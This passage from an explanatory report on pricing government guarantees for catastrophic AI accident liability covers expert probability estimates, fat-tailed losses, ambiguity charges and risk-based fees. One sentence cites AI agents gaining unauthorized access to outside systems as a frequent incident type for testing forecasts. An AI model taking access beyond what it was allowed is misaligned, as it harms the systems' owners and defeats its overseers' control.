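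The average may be wrong even if everyone answers honestly, since the score does not depend on whether an accident happens. If every expert overlooks the same kind of accident, the method rewards them for reporting a probability that is too low. Trout says the available studies of the scoring method agree with the theory but more tests are needed.

Experts' estimates for other guarantees give little reason for confidence. The 2002 study for Fannie Mae and CBO's July 2008 estimate both put the expected cost far below what the Treasury later paid for the rescue, and estimates of the chance of a severe accident at Canadian reactors differed thirteenfold. These cases show that experts' probabilities may not be even roughly correct, but they don't prove that experts generally underestimate rare events, because low estimates followed by a rescue attract more attention than the many correct estimates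 that a disaster was unlikely.

It would also take a long time to find out which AI experts were right. Five claim-free years at five independent developers would favor an expert who said 0.1% over one who said 1% by a factor of only about 1.25. If one common cause drove the risk at all five, the factor would be 1.05. The government could test both experts' predictions of more frequent events, such as AI agents gaining unauthorized access to outside systems, but someone who predicts these well may still misjudge how often one becomes a catastrophe.

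The result also depends on how the government combines the experts' answers, as it does with estimates of terrorist attacks. Suppose four equally credible experts give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

| Way of combining the answers | Probability | Expected cost of the five guarantees a year |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.27% | $0.5 billion |
| Median | 0.55% | $1.1 billion |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.53% | $3.1 billion |

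If the government thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, only the arithmetic mean of their estimates gives the correct expected cost. But that mean depends mostly on the expert who said 5%, so one person can largely determine the fee, whether that person is alarmist or unusually perceptive.

### Fat tails

The illustration assumes that every accident uses up the whole $40 billion layer. A real estimate would also need the probability of each possible size of loss. If losses have a fat tail, that probability falls slowly as losses grow, and a few enormous accidents can account for most of the average loss.

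One common curve sets the chance that harm exceeds x at:

S(x) = 1% × (15.5/x)^α

Here x is in billions of dollars, and the curve applies to losses above $15.5 billion, where the guarantee in the earlier example started to pay. The tail exponent, α, plays the same role as b in the reactor calculation. An accident that causes at least twice as much harm is a quarter as likely when α is 2 and half as likely when α is 1.

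The next table shows the average yearly cost for one developer. The chance of a claim is still 1%, but some claims now use only part of the $40 billion layer.

| Tail exponent, α | Cost of the $40 billion layer | Average harm above the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $112 million | $43 million |
| 1.5 | $146 million | $164 million |
| 1.1 | $186 million | $1.4 billion |
| 1 | $198 million | Infinite |

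A cap makes the government's cost much less sensitive to the shape of the tail. Between the first and last rows, the cost of the layer rises by only about 77%, while the average harm left to victims rises from $43 million to infinity. In reality the total harm would be finite, but its average would depend on the largest accident the estimator considered possible.

Fat tails also make it risky to extrapolate from smaller claims. Suppose the developers' records showed that accidents causing at least $1 billion of harm happened once every five years. If α is 1, accidents causing at least $40 billion would be 1/40 as likely, or 0.5% a year. If α is 2, they would be 1/1,600 as likely, or 0.0125% a year. Estimating α well enough to tell these cases apart requires data on several losses much larger than $1 billion, which no AI developer has.

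### Charging for an unknown probability

Economists call it "ambiguity" when people don't know the probabilities, and many insurers charge extra for it. If insurers knew that the risk was 1% at each of many independent developers, good and bad years would average out over time. But insurers who don't know the probability may undercharge every developer every year, and insuring more developers would not reduce this uncertainty. Ten years of the five guarantees would cost an average of $0.2 billion if the true probability were 0.01%, and $100 billion if it were 5%.

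An estimator can separate the charge for ambiguity from the expected loss. With equal weights on the four possible probabilities, the five guarantees have an expected cost of $3.1 billion a year. That figure already allows for the estimator's uncertainty about which probability is right. A very cautious insurer might instead charge for the highest probability it considers plausible, which would give $10 billion. An insurer that gave that worst case a weight of one quarter and the average a weight of three quarters would charge:

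0.25 × $10 billion + 0.75 × $3.1 billion = $4.8 billion

The charge for ambiguity is then about $1.7 billion a year. An estimator can't use market prices or past claims to choose the weight. Reti and Weil's multiple of 4 to 6 presumably includes charges for ambiguity, market risk and tying up capital, but they don't say how much of it is for each.

A government should treat this charge like the charge for market risk, leaving it out when forecasting its average payments but including it when measuring how much it is giving the developers. In the example, the guarantee would have an expected cost of $3.1 billion and a private price of at least $4.8 billion.

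### What rough estimates can support

The government can limit its losses even without a reliable probability. A $100 billion cap sets the maximum payout however likely a claim is, provided later lawmakers keep to it. In the fat-tail calculation, a layer with fixed limits also has a much narrower range of costs than an unlimited promise.

A rough estimate can also show whether a proposed fee is plausible. If the five developers together paid $50 million a year for $200 billion of cover, the government would break even only if the chance of a full loss at each developer were 0.025% a year, or 1 in 4,000. Lawmakers may not be able to tell whether the true chance is 0.5% or 1%, but they can ask what evidence supports 1 in 4,000. Five years without a claim would not be enough, because that record would be almost as likely if the chance were 1 in 1,000.

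Setting relative fees takes less information than setting the total. Suppose independent tests give the five developers risk scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. If the total fee were $2 billion, the two safest developers would pay $200 million each, the next two $400 million each and the riskiest $800 million. If the estimated average probability were ten times too high, all the fees should fall to a tenth, but each developer's share would stay the same. Ronn and Verma similarly found that the ranking of banks by risk was more stable than the total value of their insurance.

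The scores would have to measure the danger of extreme accidents, and it is unclear whether current tests do. aashishreddy argues that insurers would need standardized safety evaluations and a better understanding of how AI models work internally to tell safer firms from riskier ones. Reti and Weil would combine existing evaluations into a Catastrophic Risk Index and add a surcharge for developers with worse scores. Developers might learn to improve their scores without reducing the risk. Scores for individual developers are also of little use for detecting a weakness in a supplier that all five use.

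### The case for charging a price anyway

The best argument for setting a price is that the government is exposed whether or not it sets one. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help to a critical industry or to the victims of a major disaster. If that is right, developers already have some implicit protection and pay nothing for it. A fee of zero would be correct only if there were no chance of a rescue or a relief payment, so a rough positive estimate is probably more accurate.

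An inaccurate fee can also improve developers' decisions. Suppose a developer could halve its accident risk, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $50 million a year on safety. That would reduce the expected cost of its $40 billion layer by $200 million. If the fee fell by the same amount, the developer would save money by making the change. If the government had set all fees at half the right level, the fee would fall by $100 million, which is still more than the developer would spend. But if fees were a tenth of the right level, the fee would fall by only $20 million, and the developer would have no financial reason to act. In this example, the fee can therefore be too low by a factor of almost four and still lead to the right choice.

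To charge developers different fees, the government or its insurers would have to inspect them, and the inspections may be more useful than the fees themselves. aashishreddy describes nuclear insurers sending their own engineers to examine plants and recommend improvements. Because reactor operators shared the cost of large accidents, they also had a reason to monitor one another. Similar inspections of AI developers could reveal weaknesses and build a record of smaller incidents, even if the first fees were little better than guesses.

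Private insurance could provide more evidence over time. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and models. They expect extreme risks to need separate arrangements, so the prices of those policies could not be used directly for the government's layer. The policies could still show whether insurers' estimates for large but insurable losses were roughly right.

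A written guarantee could also make matters worse. If the fee were far too low, developers might take more risk, and customers and investors might pay less attention to safety. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by keeping developers' own money at risk below the public layer, capping the total, and revising the fees each year. Trout recommends an expiration date or a gradual transfer of the risk to private companies. Under those conditions, a rough fee would probably be better than an unpriced promise. But a government that has made no promise, and could actually refuse to rescue the industry, has much less reason to create a guarantee just to charge for it.
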